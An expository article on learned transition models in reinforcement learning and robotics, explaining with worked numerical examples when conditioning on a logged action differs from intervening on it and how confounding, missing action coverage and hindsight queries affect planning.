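# Action-conditioned dynamics models as models of causal intervention

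## What a transition model learns and what an intervention is

An action-conditioned dynamics model, or transition model, is a statistical model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use such models for planning. A search procedure uses the model to predict the outcome of each candidate action, and the system carries out the action with the best predicted outcome. Control engineers have long estimated such models from recorded inputs and outputs, a practice they call system identification. Much of the recent work uses the term "world models", which is loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), it covers everything from learned simulators to models that generate future observations and actions together.

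A transition model is trained on records of what happened after somebody acted, but a planner uses it to predict what would happen if the planner acted. In Judea Pearl's notation, p(y|x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x occurred, and p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. The two can differ. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024) classify supervised learning as "seeing" and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward, as "doing". Whether a vehicle will avoid an accident if it brakes hard is their example of a question about doing. A transition model involves both, because people fit it by supervised learning and then use it to choose actions.

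### Fitting the model to logged data

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Real sensors seldom capture the full state, so practical systems often feed the model a history of observations and past actions instead. Here, s stands for whatever description of the present the model receives, even if it is incomplete.

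The data are logged triples (s, a, s'). The actions came from a behaviour policy, the possibly unknown rule by which human demonstrators, remote operators or an earlier version of the agent chose them. Large datasets often mix several such policies. The model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that maximise the sum of log p_θ(s'|s,a) over all the triples, so that the model assigns high probability to the observed next states.

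To see what this converges to, take one pair (s, a) and collect all the triples in which it occurs. The average log-probability over that collection is highest when p_θ(·|s,a) matches the frequencies of the different next states in it. Do the same for every pair, let the amount of data grow, and the fit approaches

p(s'|s,a) = p(s,a,s') / p(s,a),

a conditional probability of the joint distribution behind the logs. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts the same fact another way: maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, spells out the conditions. The class of models must contain the true conditional and the optimiser must find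 the best fit, and even then the match holds only for almost every input under the data distribution. For finite data, a lemma in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the squared error of the fit by a quantity that shrinks roughly as one over the number of samples. That bound, too, is an average over the states and actions that the behaviour policy visits. As *AnyGoal* (2026) puts it, logged transitions reflect the pairings of state and action that the behaviour policy induced, rather than arbitrary interventions at each state.

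One might reply that the behaviour policy drops out of the conditional. By the chain rule, the joint distribution of action and next state is the product of a policy and a dynamics term, π(a|s) × p(s'|s,a), and dividing by π(a|s) leaves the dynamics term alone. The algebra is right. It does not show that the remaining term describes the environment by itself. Suppose the people who produced the data also responded to some fact u, which affects the next state and which the logs omit. Then

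p(s'|s,a) = Σ_u p(u|s,a) × p(s'|s,a,u), where p(u|s,a) is proportional to p(u|s) × π(a|s,u).

The learned weights again depend on the behaviour policy. A confounder is a variable, like u, that affects both the action and the outcome but is not an input to the model. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) stress in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that when there is a confounder, neither more data nor a more expressive model will in general recover the effect of setting the action. The extra data come from the same joint distribution, and a more expressive model only fits that distribution more closely.

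### The do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it. Each variable v has a factor p(v | parents of v), and the joint distribution is the product of all the factors. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give the standard definition of an intervention, which cuts this product short. To apply do(a), delete the factor p(a | parents of a), insert the chosen value of a wherever it appears in the remaining factors, and leave those factors as they are. With the unrecorded u as a parent of both the action and the next state, the two distributions are:

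- observational: p(u, a, s' | s) = p(u|s) × π(a|s,u) × p(s'|s,a,u)
- interventional: p(u, s' | s, do(a)) = p(u|s) × p(s'|s,a,u)

Summing over u in the interventional line gives

p(s'|s,do(a)) = Σ_u p(u|s) × p(s'|s,a,u).

The interventional distribution differs from the fitted conditional only in that it weights each u by p(u|s) instead of p(u|s,a). An action that a demonstrator chooses is evidence about the demonstrator's reasons, but an action imposed from outside is not, because the intervention removes the arrow from those reasons to the action.

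Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, describes the do(x) calculation as simulating "a minimally invasive intervention" that sets a variable X to the value x and leaves all other relationships unaltered. He defends this idealisation even for variables that nobody can set directly, such as cholesterol level. A decision maker can use the result to judge how much any future treatment could achieve through its effect on cholesterol, excluding side effects. An agent's own actions are an easier case because the agent can set them directly. Pearl writes the reward that a reinforcement learning algorithm tries to maximise as E[Y|do(I), s], the expected stream of payoffs Y from performing action I in state s.

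In a simulator, one can carry out the intervention literally. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the full state of a simulated scene, including the state of its random-number generator, and run it forward twice, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, normally doing nothing. Only the action differs between the runs, so the difference between the two futures is the effect of the action in that state. In one of their tests on images, training on these differences cut the model's error in predicting action effects by 28.4% compared with a control trained on the same runs as ordinary examples. Driving logs record only the future that followed the action taken, so they lack the second run needed for this comparison.

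### A driving example

Schulte and Poupart, adapting a case from Zhang and colleagues, describe a driving agent that learns from drone footage of traffic. The footage shows the positions of the cars but not their tail lights, and the human drivers in it brake partly because of the tail lights ahead of them. Some invented numbers make the consequence exact. In a given traffic situation:

- The lead car brakes with probability 0.3, and the log does not record this.
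- The driver behind brakes with probability 0.9 if the lead car brakes and 0.1 if it does not.
- A near-collision has probability 0.8 if the lead car brakes and the driver keeps speed, and 0.2 if both brake.
- If the lead car does not brake, a near-collision has probability 0.02 whatever the driver does.

In 10,000 such moments the expected counts are these.

| Lead car | Driver | Moments | Near-collisions |
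|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 2,700 | 540 |
| brakes | keeps speed | 300 | 240 |
| does not brake | brakes | 700 | 14 |
| does not brake | keeps speed | 6,300 | 126 |

A model without access to the lead car's braking pools the rows that share a driver action. Braking then goes with 554 near-collisions in 3,400 moments, and keeping speed with 366 in 6,600:

p(near-collision | brake) = 554 / 3,400 = 0.163

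p(near-collision | keep) = 366 / 6,600 = 0.055

A perfectly fitted transition model returns exactly these numbers, and by them braking is about three times as dangerous as keeping speed. Under an intervention the lead car brakes with probability 0.3 regardless of what the driver does:

p(near-collision | do(brake)) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

p(near-collision | do(keep)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.254

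The ranking of the two actions has reversed because drivers in the log brake mostly at dangerous moments. The lead car is braking in 79% of the cases where the driver brakes, and in under 5% of the cases where the driver keeps speed. The pooled model cannot separate the effect of braking from the danger already present.

A more attentive demonstrator might brake with probability 0.99 when the lead car brakes and 0.01 when it does not. The conditional value for braking then rises to 0.196 and the one for keeping speed falls to 0.023, while both interventional values stay the same. Conclusions drawn from the log about the effect of braking therefore become less accurate as the driver becomes more attentive.

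Confounding can bias the estimated value of an action without changing how the actions rank. In Schulte and Poupart's worked example, a hockey player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if he shoots, is healthy and close, and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who cannot see the player's health observes that shots from close range go in half the time. If the coach ordered a shot from close range, it would go in only a quarter of the time, because the player might be unhealthy. The coach would overestimate the chance of a goal but would still be right to order the shot, since not shooting never scores.

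The driving planner, however, chooses the wrong action. Zhu writes planning as a search for the sequence of actions that minimises the expected distance between the learned model's predicted states and a goal. The optimiser sets these actions independently of the lead car's tail lights, so setting them is an intervention, but the model returns the conditional probability for each. A planner that minimises near-collisions will therefore keep speed, because the model predicts near-collisions in 5.5% of cases, when they will actually follow in 25.4%. Many systems execute only the first planned action and then plan again from a new observation. This corrects for surprises along the way, but it would not correct this error, because the model would again rank keeping speed above braking in the same situation. A test on held-out logs would not expose the error either, because fresh data from the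 same drivers would confirm 0.163 and 0.055. Resani and Shi warn that prediction error does not show when a model has fitted the logs by crediting the wrong variable.

The planner uses the conditional as if it were the interventional quantity. Yu warns that an observational predictor "is not automatically an interventional world model". The substitution does no harm where the two quantities coincide, for instance when the model receives everything the demonstrator responded to and the data contain every action in question. Where they differ, a planner that uses the conditional chooses actions for what they indicate rather than for what they cause, which is the point at issue between evidential and causal decision theory.

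### Fixing an action and replacing a policy

Rezende and colleagues define an intervention as any change that replaces one or more factors of the joint distribution with new ones. A policy intervention replaces the behaviour policy π(a|s,u) with a new rule ψ for selecting actions, as when a trained agent starts driving the car. The do-operator is the special case in which the new rule puts all its probability on a single action, such as braking in do(brake).

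The distinction matters because a replacement rule may respond to circumstances. The original driver's rule leads to 920 near-collisions in 10,000 moments, a rate of 0.092. A rule that brakes just as often, 34% of the time, but ignores the lead car has a rate of 0.34 × 0.074 + 0.66 × 0.254 = 0.193. The two rules take the same actions in the same proportions, but the second produces about twice as many near-collisions. Correct values for do(brake) and do(keep) are therefore not enough to evaluate a policy that depends on the tail light, because each value averages over whether the lead car is braking. Evaluating that policy requires the probability of a near-collision under each action, both when the lead car is braking and when it is not.

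Let q_θ be a learned model that approximates the true distribution p. Rezende and colleagues call q_θ causally correct with respect to a set of interventions if, for every replacement rule ψ in the set, applying ψ to q_θ gives a good approximation to the result of applying ψ to p. Under this definition, describing a world model as causal is incomplete without specifying the set.

The pooled driving model, with its estimates of 0.163 and 0.055, is accurate as long as the same drivers keep following the same rule, but it is wrong for both do(brake) and do(keep). A model with 0.074 and 0.254 instead would be causally correct for fixed actions and for any rule that ignores the lead car. A model that included the lead car's braking as a variable, with the right probabilities, would be correct for every replacement of the driver's policy. Even this model would be wrong if rain lengthened braking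 distances, because rain changes the factor for near-collisions, not the driver's rule. Rezende and colleagues restrict their method to policy changes and leave other interventions in the environment to future work.

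## When conditioning on the action equals intervening on it

The pooled driving model was wrong because it averaged over the unrecorded fact u with weights p(u|s,a), whereas the effect of setting the action requires p(u|s). If these weights are equal, so are p(s'|s,a) and p(s'|s,do(a)). The weights are equal when u is independent of the action given the state. Their ratio is π(a|s,u) / π(a|s), so this independence holds exactly when the behaviour policy gives a the same probability at every possible value of u. The demonstrator's actions can depend on s in any way, as long as they do not also depend on u.

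Subtracting the interventional probability from the fitted one gives the size of the error:

p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,do(a)) = Cov_u[π(a|s,u), p(s'|s,u,a)] / π(a|s),

where the covariance is over u with the weights p(u|s). In the driving example, the lead car brakes 30% of the time. When it does, the driver behind is more likely to brake by 0.8, and a near-collision after braking is more likely by 0.18. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.030. Dividing by 0.34, the overall frequency of braking, gives 0.089, which is the difference between the fitted 0.163 and the true 0.074.

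The covariance is zero if the policy does not depend on u, or if the outcome does not depend on u once the action is given. Schulte and Poupart give a variant of their hockey example in which the player's health still affects whether he shoots but no longer affects whether the shot goes in. Conditioning on a shot and intervening to make him shoot then give the same scoring probability, 1/2. A hidden cause of the action makes the two differ only if it also affects the outcome by some other route.

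### Conditioning on the causes of the action

We can't check the independence of u in a log that omits u. It is often easier to find out what determined the actions, and Lemma 1 of Schulte and Poupart shows that this can be enough. If the variables X include every parent of the action in the causal graph, then p(y|x,do(a)) = p(y|x,a) for any outcome y.

The proof uses the fact that the observational joint distribution is the truncated product that defines do(a) times one extra factor, p(a | parents of a). To compute p(y|x,a), we sum the joint distribution over all variables except X, Y and A, then divide by the same sum taken over Y as well. Because x fixes the values of all the parents of a, the extra factor is the same in every term of both sums and cancels. The remaining ratio is p(y|x,do(a)).

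This works even if the learner does not know the graph, as long as its inputs include the causes of the action. Schulte and Poupart also prove a version in which the action can have its own source of randomness, such as the random number that a stochastic policy draws, provided nothing else depends on that source.

Back-door adjustment is the more general method. A back-door path is a route through the graph from the action to the outcome, regardless of the direction of the arrows, that starts with an arrow into the action. These paths can create an association that is not an effect of the action. Each of them passes through a parent of the action, so conditioning on all the parents blocks them all. A smaller set z can also do the job if, together with s, it blocks every back-door path and contains no effects of the action. If the planner will not have z when it acts, one can average over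 it:

p(y|s,do(a)) = Σ_z p(z|s) × p(y|s,z,a).

The variables we condition on must not include effects of the action, but in logged data they can. A driving log with coarse time stamps may include the car's own brake light in the state in which the driver decided to brake, even though braking turned the light on.

In the driving example, adding the lead car's braking to the state keeps the four rows of the table separate. Behind a braking car, near-collisions follow 540 of 2,700 decisions to brake and 240 of 300 decisions to keep speed, so the rates are 0.2 and 0.8. Behind a car that is not braking, they follow 14 of 700 and 126 of 6,300, and both rates are 0.02. These rates match the probabilities used to construct the example, and a planner that uses them will brake behind a braking car. With the more attentive demonstrator, the expected counts behind a braking car become 594 of 2,970 and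 24 of 30, and the rates are still 0.2 and 0.8. His attentiveness no longer biases the estimates, but it leaves a tenth as many examples of keeping speed behind a braking car.

If the training log records the tail lights but the deployed car cannot detect them, back-door adjustment averages over the two cases and recovers the interventional values, 0.074 and 0.254. Schulte and Poupart doubt that this helps much in offline learning, because the learner usually lacks the variable it would have to average over. They suggest that the demonstrator could do the averaging and pass on the result. The method is more directly useful when the vehicles that collect the data have better sensors than those that use the model.

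### Four assumptions

A single derivation shows what the equality requires:

p(s'|s,do(a))
= Σ_u p(u|s,do(a)) × p(s'|s,u,do(a))
= Σ_u p(u|s) × p(s'|s,u,a), by modularity
= Σ_u p(u|s,a) × p(s'|s,u,a), by no hidden common cause
= p(s'|s,a).

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a proposal for robots that push and grasp objects, names these two assumptions and adds positivity and consistency.

Modularity is the assumption that only the rule for selecting actions changes when the planner takes over, so p(u|s) and the outcome probabilities stay the same as in the log. In the driving example, putting a planner in control of the car behind must not make the lead car more likely to brake. This assumption would be false if the lead driver had learned to predict the planner.

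If there is no hidden common cause, p(u|s) can be replaced with p(u|s,a). The pooled driving model fails at this step. Yang and colleagues state the assumption using a potential outcome, S'(a), which is the next state that would follow if someone set the action to a. They require S'(a) to be independent of the action the behaviour policy chose, given the recorded history.

Positivity ensures that the last line is defined, because it rules out conditioning on an event that never happens. A trained network will still output a number for a state and action that never occurred together, but the derivation gives no reason to trust that number. *AnyGoal* warns that a model may even learn to ignore its action input when the data contain only a narrow range of actions for each state.

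Consistency requires that when the log contains a, the recorded next state is S'(a). The "brake" in the log must therefore be the same manoeuvre as the "brake" that the planner will carry out. If the label covers both gentle and hard braking, p(s'|s,u,a) describes a mixture of the two that the planner may not reproduce.

Counting can reveal missing actions in a log. The other three assumptions need knowledge of how the data arose, or an experiment.

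### Hidden physics without confounding

Yang and colleagues prove that a hidden variable can affect the outcome without breaking the equality. Their robot cannot directly observe the masses of the objects in front of it or the friction between them, and these properties affect both what it has seen so far and what will happen next. But the behaviour policy chooses actions using only the recorded history h and some private randomness, so every back-door path from the action to the outcome runs through h. Once h is fixed, the action provides no further evidence about the mass, so p(mass|h,a) = p(mass|h).

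In this invented example, a block's weight is a hidden variable but not a confounder. Half of the blocks on a table are heavy. A gentle test push moves a heavy block only a short way with probability 0.8, and a light block with probability 0.2, so a block that slides a short way is heavy with probability 0.8. A hard push brings a heavy block to its target with probability 0.7, but a light one, which tends to overshoot, with probability 0.2. Suppose the behaviour policy depends only on the test result, and pushes hard in 90% of cases after a short slide and 10% after a long one. Among the hard pushes that follow a short slide, 80% of the blocks are heavy, the same share as before the policy chose. The success rate of these pushes in the log is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, and a planner that pushes hard after a short slide will succeed at the same rate.

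Now suppose a human operator who has felt the block's weight chooses the push. He pushes hard with probability 0.9 if the block is heavy and 0.1 if it is light. Given a short slide and a hard push, the block is heavy with probability 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.97, so the success rate in the log is 0.69. When the planner chooses a hard push after a short slide, its success rate will still be 0.60. The robot knows equally little about the mass in both cases. The estimate is wrong in the second case because the operator acted on information missing from the log.

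The result also depends on giving the model the whole history. If the model received only the current image and not the test result, even the policy without access to the weight would bias its predictions. Heavy blocks make up 74% of the blocks that this policy pushes hard but 50% of all blocks, so the model would predict a success rate of 0.57 for a hard push, when the true average over all blocks is 0.45.

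The proof is the only support for the proposition, because Yang and colleagues describe an experimental design but report no results. The design uses simulated tasks, including CausalWorld, a robotics benchmark in which experimenters can vary masses, sizes and other properties. At selected moments they would clone the simulator to compare actions from the same state, much as Resani and Shi do. One condition would deliberately violate the assumption of no hidden common cause by giving the behaviour policy privileged information, to test whether the equality fails where the proof implies it should.

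### Sequences of actions

Planners usually compare sequences of actions. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the target as p(o_{t+1:t+H} | h_t, do(a_{t:t+H−1})), the distribution of the next H observations, given the history, if the agent sets the next H actions.

Sequences are more complicated because an observation between two actions can be both an effect of the earlier action and a cause of the later one. Suppose a driver may lift off the accelerator, then sees whether the gap ahead is short, and either brakes or keeps his speed. The gap becomes short with probability 0.1 if he lifts off and 0.5 if he does not. A near-collision has probability 0.6 if the gap is short and he keeps his speed, 0.2 if it is short and he brakes, and 0.02 if it is long.

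The calculation has to include the gap, since drivers brake when it is short. But ordinary back-door adjustment treats the gap as a fixed background fact, so it would weight short gaps by their overall frequency, which is 0.3 if half the drivers lift off. The estimated risk of keeping speed would then be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.194 whether or not the driver had lifted off first. The adjustment would miss the entire benefit of lifting off, which comes from lengthening the gap.

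James Robins solved this problem for epidemiology in 1986. Doctors often adjust a treatment in response to test results that the earlier treatment has already changed. His formula weights each intermediate observation o by its probability given the actions before it:

p(y|s,do(a₁,a₂)) = Σ_o p(o|s,a₁) × p(y|s,a₁,o,a₂).

The risk of lifting off and then keeping speed is now 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078. The risk of staying on the accelerator and then keeping speed is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31.

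Pearl and Robins stated the corresponding graphical requirement, the sequential back-door condition, in 1995. For each action in the plan, the earlier actions and a set of observations available by then must block every back-door path from that action to the outcome. Paths that enter through later actions can be ignored, because the plan sets those actions too. The observations must not be effects of the current action or any later action.

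A transition model that predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in as input computes Robins's sum by construction. If its input at every step contains all the causes of the recorded action, the sequence meets the condition. A model that predicts the last state directly from the first, without the observations in between, has no such guarantee.

Schulte and Poupart prove the corresponding result for long-run value. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and following a given policy afterwards. It is computed recursively from one-step rewards and transitions, so if conditioning and intervening agree on those, they agree on the Q-value. Errors in the one-step quantities also carry through the recursion. Suppose a policy has a hockey player close to the goal shoot half the time. If he does not shoot, his team keeps its position with probability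 1/2 and he faces the same choice again. With the observed scoring rate of 1/2 per shot, the value V of being close satisfies V = 1/4 + V/4, so V = 1/3. With the interventional rate of 1/4, V = 1/8 + V/4, so V = 1/6, half the value the confounded model gives.

### Which data sets qualify

Schulte and Poupart turn Lemma 1 into a test that does not require drawing a graph. The behaviour policy and the learned policy are observation-equivalent if they act on the same observations, even if they choose different actions. When they are, the learner observes everything the behaviour policy used to choose the recorded actions, so the lemma applies.

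| Source of the data | Observation-equivalent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy: the policy under evaluation generated the data | yes | both policies are the same |
| Online: the agent acts and learns from its own experience | yes | its earlier actions responded to the same inputs |
| Fully observed environment | yes | the demonstrator had no extra information |
| Offline and partly observed, with the same inputs for demonstrator and learner | yes | the learner has everything the demonstrator used |
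| Offline and partly observed, with extra inputs for the demonstrator | no | the extra inputs may affect both action and outcome |

Online data qualify even when the agent explores, which it commonly does by taking a random action with some small probability and otherwise following the current policy. The exploring policy differs from the current one, but both use the same observations. Past transitions stored in a replay buffer for later training qualify for the same reason. Schulte and Poupart's example of full observability is AlphaGo, the Go program whose training began with recorded games between masters. Both players see the whole board, so the records include everything about the position that the masters could have responded to.

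Conditioning on the action can therefore differ from intervening on it only when the data are offline, off-policy and partly observed, and the demonstrator had relevant information that the learner lacks. In Schulte and Poupart's slides, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, the hockey coach's second mistake is that, after learning from a rival team's shots, he blames his own players when they score less often on his orders.

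The test compares two policies, whereas the lemma is about the model's inputs. Even within a single agent, if the policy uses a long camera history and the transition model receives only a compressed summary, the summary may leave out something that influenced the action. Online data would then bias the model even though the agent had the missing information.

Yu and colleagues draw a similar distinction in robotics. In fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups, the log contains everything the controller used to choose its actions, so conditioning gives the right answer as long as the data cover the relevant actions. They consider such complete logs less common than the recent literature suggests, partly because models increasingly learn from videos of people, where another model has to infer the actions.

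### Whether an agent knows the causes of its own actions

Schulte and Poupart's argument for online learning depends on the agent having access to the causes of its own actions. They discuss a counterexample from Bareinboim in which a casino gambler's choices depend on how drunk he is. The gambler learns online, from his own play, but may be unaware of one of the causes of his choices.

Suppose he is drunk half the time without noticing. He goes for the left machine when sober and the right one when drunk. The casino has worked this out and sets the machines so that the one he is drawn to pays out 10% of the time and the other pays out 40%. His own records show a 10% win rate on each machine. If he tossed a coin instead, he would win 25% of the time on either. If he always played the machine he was not drawn to, he would win 40% of the time.

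The 40% comes from treating the gambler's inclination as one more observation. Bareinboim and colleagues develop a decision criterion in which an agent considers the action it first intended before deciding what to do. The inclination lies between the drunkenness and the choice, so including it among the inputs restores the condition of Lemma 1. But the gambler would have to act against his inclination some of the time to satisfy positivity. The hockey example has the same structure. Shots that the coach orders score 1/4 of the time overall, 1/2 of the time when the player would have shot anyway, and never when he would have held back.

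Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program differs from a gambler because the program's interface defines its possible inputs, and these cause its outputs. This seems right for software if two conditions hold. The log must contain the action that the program issued and the vehicle carried out, with no unrecorded override by a safety driver. The program's random numbers must also not affect the environment, as they might in a simulator that uses one random stream for both. The reply does not cover human demonstrators, who may be no better than the gambler at identifying what made them act.

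### What would have happened instead

A correct interventional model predicts what will follow an action, but it does not generally determine what would have followed a different action in a case whose outcome is already known. Schulte and Poupart call a question of this second kind a hindsight query. In one of their examples, a healthy player close to the goal does not shoot, and his team scores a moment later. We can infer from the goal that the goalkeeper is unhealthy, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in. The interventional probability that a shot goes in is 1/2, because it averages over healthy and unhealthy goalkeepers.

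Answering a hindsight query means using the known outcome to update the probabilities of the hidden variables, then setting the alternative action and predicting the result. The update requires a structural causal model, which, unlike transition probabilities, specifies how each outcome follows from its causes and from hidden noise.

Yang and colleagues prove that records of what happened cannot determine what would have happened under a different action. Let U be random noise with a standard normal distribution. In one world, the next state is U whichever of two actions the agent takes. In another, it is U after the first action and −U after the second. The next state has the same distribution after either action in both worlds, so we cannot distinguish the worlds using logs or randomised experiments that observe one action per trial. But for the same U, switching actions would change the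 next state by 2U in the second world and leave it unchanged in the first.

The driving example has the same gap. Suppose the lead car braked, the driver behind kept speed, and a near-collision followed. The interventional probability of a near-collision is 0.8 if the driver keeps speed and 0.2 if the driver brakes. If braking never causes a near-collision that keeping speed would have avoided, it prevents 0.6 of the 0.8, so the probability that it would have prevented this one is 0.75. But braking might also cause some near-collisions, for instance with a car behind the driver. If all of the 0.2 are of this kind, braking prevents every near-collision that keeping speed would have caused, and the probability is 1. The same interventional model is compatible with any probability from 0.75 to 1.

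A planner that maximises the expected outcome does not need this information, since it has to choose before the outcome occurs. In their slides, Schulte and Poupart say that the use of hindsight queries in reinforcement learning is unclear, though they mention a proposal to generate extra training examples with them. Yang and colleagues propose a more specific use, in which a planner rejects a change of plan if it is too likely to make things worse in the same physical situation. When the car ahead is braking, the probability that switching from keeping speed to braking makes things worse could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Yang and colleagues get a single value by assuming that the hidden physics and the noise stay the same across actions, and that the action affects the outcome only through the contacts and forces it creates between objects. Researchers can test that assumption with cloned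 simulator runs, but not with ordinary driving logs.

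## Which actions the data contain and what the action labels record

A log can leave the effect of an action undetermined even when no variables are hidden. If a controller always takes the same action in a given state, the log contains no evidence about what other actions would do there. Positivity then fails, and the model's predictions for those actions depend on arbitrary details of its training.

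### A controller that never varies

Suppose that s is a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a is the steering, and that

s' = αs + βa.

If the state follows s' = αs + βa and a controller sets the action to a = −Ks, then s' = (α − βK)s. The logged data therefore determine α − βK but not α or β separately.

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and K = 1, the car stays at the same distance from the centre without steering, and halves that distance at each step with the controller running. Any pair of estimates in which α exceeds β by 0.5 fits the log perfectly. Three such pairs give the following predictions from a distance of 8.

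| Estimates of α and β | Next state if a = −8, as in the log | Next state if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (the truth) | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 and −0.25 | 4 | 2 |

The model in the middle row ignores the action. A planner that uses it and is penalized even slightly for steering will not steer. It will predict distances of 4, 2 and 1, while the car stays at 8. The model in the last row is worse, because it has the sign of the steering effect wrong. Training with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, would also tend to select this model, because its squared parameters sum to 0.125, the smallest sum of any model that fits the data perfectly. The sum for the true model is 1.25.

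More data from the same controller cannot separate these models, even with random gusts of wind, because a = −s would still hold in every record. Variation in the action that the state does not explain would help. For example, the controller could add a random number e to its steering, so that a = −s + e. From a distance of 8, it might then steer by −8 once and reach 4, and by −6 another time and reach 5. The two-unit difference in steering changed the distance reached by one unit, so β = 0.5, and α = 1 then follows from either record.

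With wind, the estimate of β has a standard error of about σ_w / (σ_e√n), where σ_w and σ_e are the standard deviations of the wind and the added steering and n is the number of records. If σ_w = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 records when σ_e = 1 and 40,000 when σ_e = 0.1. But the larger variation in steering raises the long-run variance of the car's position by 25%.

Control engineers call the general requirement persistent excitation. For this model, with φ = (s, a) at each step, the data are persistently exciting if the sum of the matrices φφᵀ over every window of some fixed length exceeds a fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix. Under a = −s, every φ is a multiple of (1, −1), so the sum is zero in the direction (1, 1). The estimates can therefore change by any multiple of (1, 1), for instance from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5), without changing the fit.

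Closed-loop identification means estimating a system while a controller is running it. Engineers often have to do this because an aircraft or a chemical plant may be unstable with the controller off. They can add a small test signal, as above, or switch between controllers, which don't have to act at random. If the car runs for a while with K = 1 and then with K = 0.5, the first log gives α − β = 0.5 and the second gives α − 0.5β = 0.75. Solving the two equations gives the true values of α and β.

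Small variations are enough here only because the equation is known to be linear, so an effect measured near a = −8 also holds at a = 0. A neural network is not guaranteed to generalize this way. It can learn the effect of small corrections from small variations around an expert's steering, but a planner that uses it to evaluate a sharp swerve still relies on extrapolation.

### When a model predicts the behaviour instead of the effect

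*AnyGoal* generalises the middle row of the table. If an expert always takes the action π(s) in state s, a model can ignore its action input, always predict the state that follows π(s), and still have zero error on both the training data and held-out data from the same expert. But if two actions in the same state lead to different results, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, so a test that pairs familiar states with familiar actions in new combinations will reveal this error.

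The benchmark builds tests of this kind by adding eight variants with new goals to four simulated tasks on which researchers commonly train world models. In the task Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, so in the training data it usually moves towards the block when the two are far apart. In the variant Avoid-T, it has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it has to lay the block across the target to form a plus shape, and in the anti-goal variant it has to push the block away from the target. Statistical checks confirm that each position, angle and action in the variants lies within the range of the training data, but the variants combine them in ways that are rare in that data.

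The models are not retrained for the variants. The planner proposes 300 action sequences, refines them over 30 rounds and carries out 25 steps before planning again. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for four models that take images as input and one that takes the true positions and angles.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 |
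| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Transformer given the true state | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 81.3 |

A predictor trained on the same episodes, but with the true state as input, succeeds every time on Avoid-T (last row), so the episodes must have contained enough variation to teach free movement. Much of the other models' failure therefore seems to come from how they represent images, which makes it weaker evidence that they learned "the agent approaches the block" instead of the effect of moving. The Sensorimotor World Model, whose training also requires it to recover the action from two successive states, does not fail on Avoid-T.

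The contact tasks are better evidence of missing coverage, because giving the predictor the true state does not prevent its failures. Its success falls from 74% to 17% when the task changes from inserting a peg to extracting one. Its prediction error on Stack-T is 476 times its error on Push-T, though this ratio overstates the difference because the error on Push-T was only 0.000005. On Avoid-T, the error rises by only 19%.

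*AnyGoal* offers no tested remedy, but it proves that a model can generalise to new combinations under certain conditions. If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the rest of the scene can be new, provided that the training data cover those inputs and the model has learned the rule that connects them to the result. For example, the position of a robot's hand depends on its previous position and the motor command, but not on a block across the table. Once the hand touches the block, the block's motion depends on the position and angle of both as well as on the command, so the data must cover many more combinations. The proof assumes that the model has already found the right rules, and *AnyGoal* states that expert data alone may not be enough to find them. It suggests mixing data from several policies, but warns that one can seldom tell whether the mixture covers enough.

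Another approach, common in offline reinforcement learning, is to keep the planner close to actions in the data, which avoids the bad predictions. In the lane example, however, the planner would have no alternatives to choose from, because the data contain only one action for each state, the one the controller took.

### Swapping the action

An action-swap test holds the state fixed, changes the action input and checks whether the prediction changes as it should. In the lane example, changing the steering from −8 to 0 should raise the predicted distance from 4 to 8. The model that ignores the action predicts 4 both times. The model with the wrong sign responds, but its prediction falls to 2. A test that measures only the size of the response would detect that the first model ignores the action, but would not detect the second model's wrong sign.

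*AnyGoal* measures how strongly the model responds to a change of action. It replaces the recorded action with each of nine alternatives and averages the change in the model's internal representation. In all four base tasks, the response was weaker where the expert's behaviour was more uniform, such as on the way to the narrow passage between two rooms. This fits the account of models that partly predict behaviour. But as the paper concedes, a weak response may be correct. Near a wall, for example, changing the action may really make less difference.

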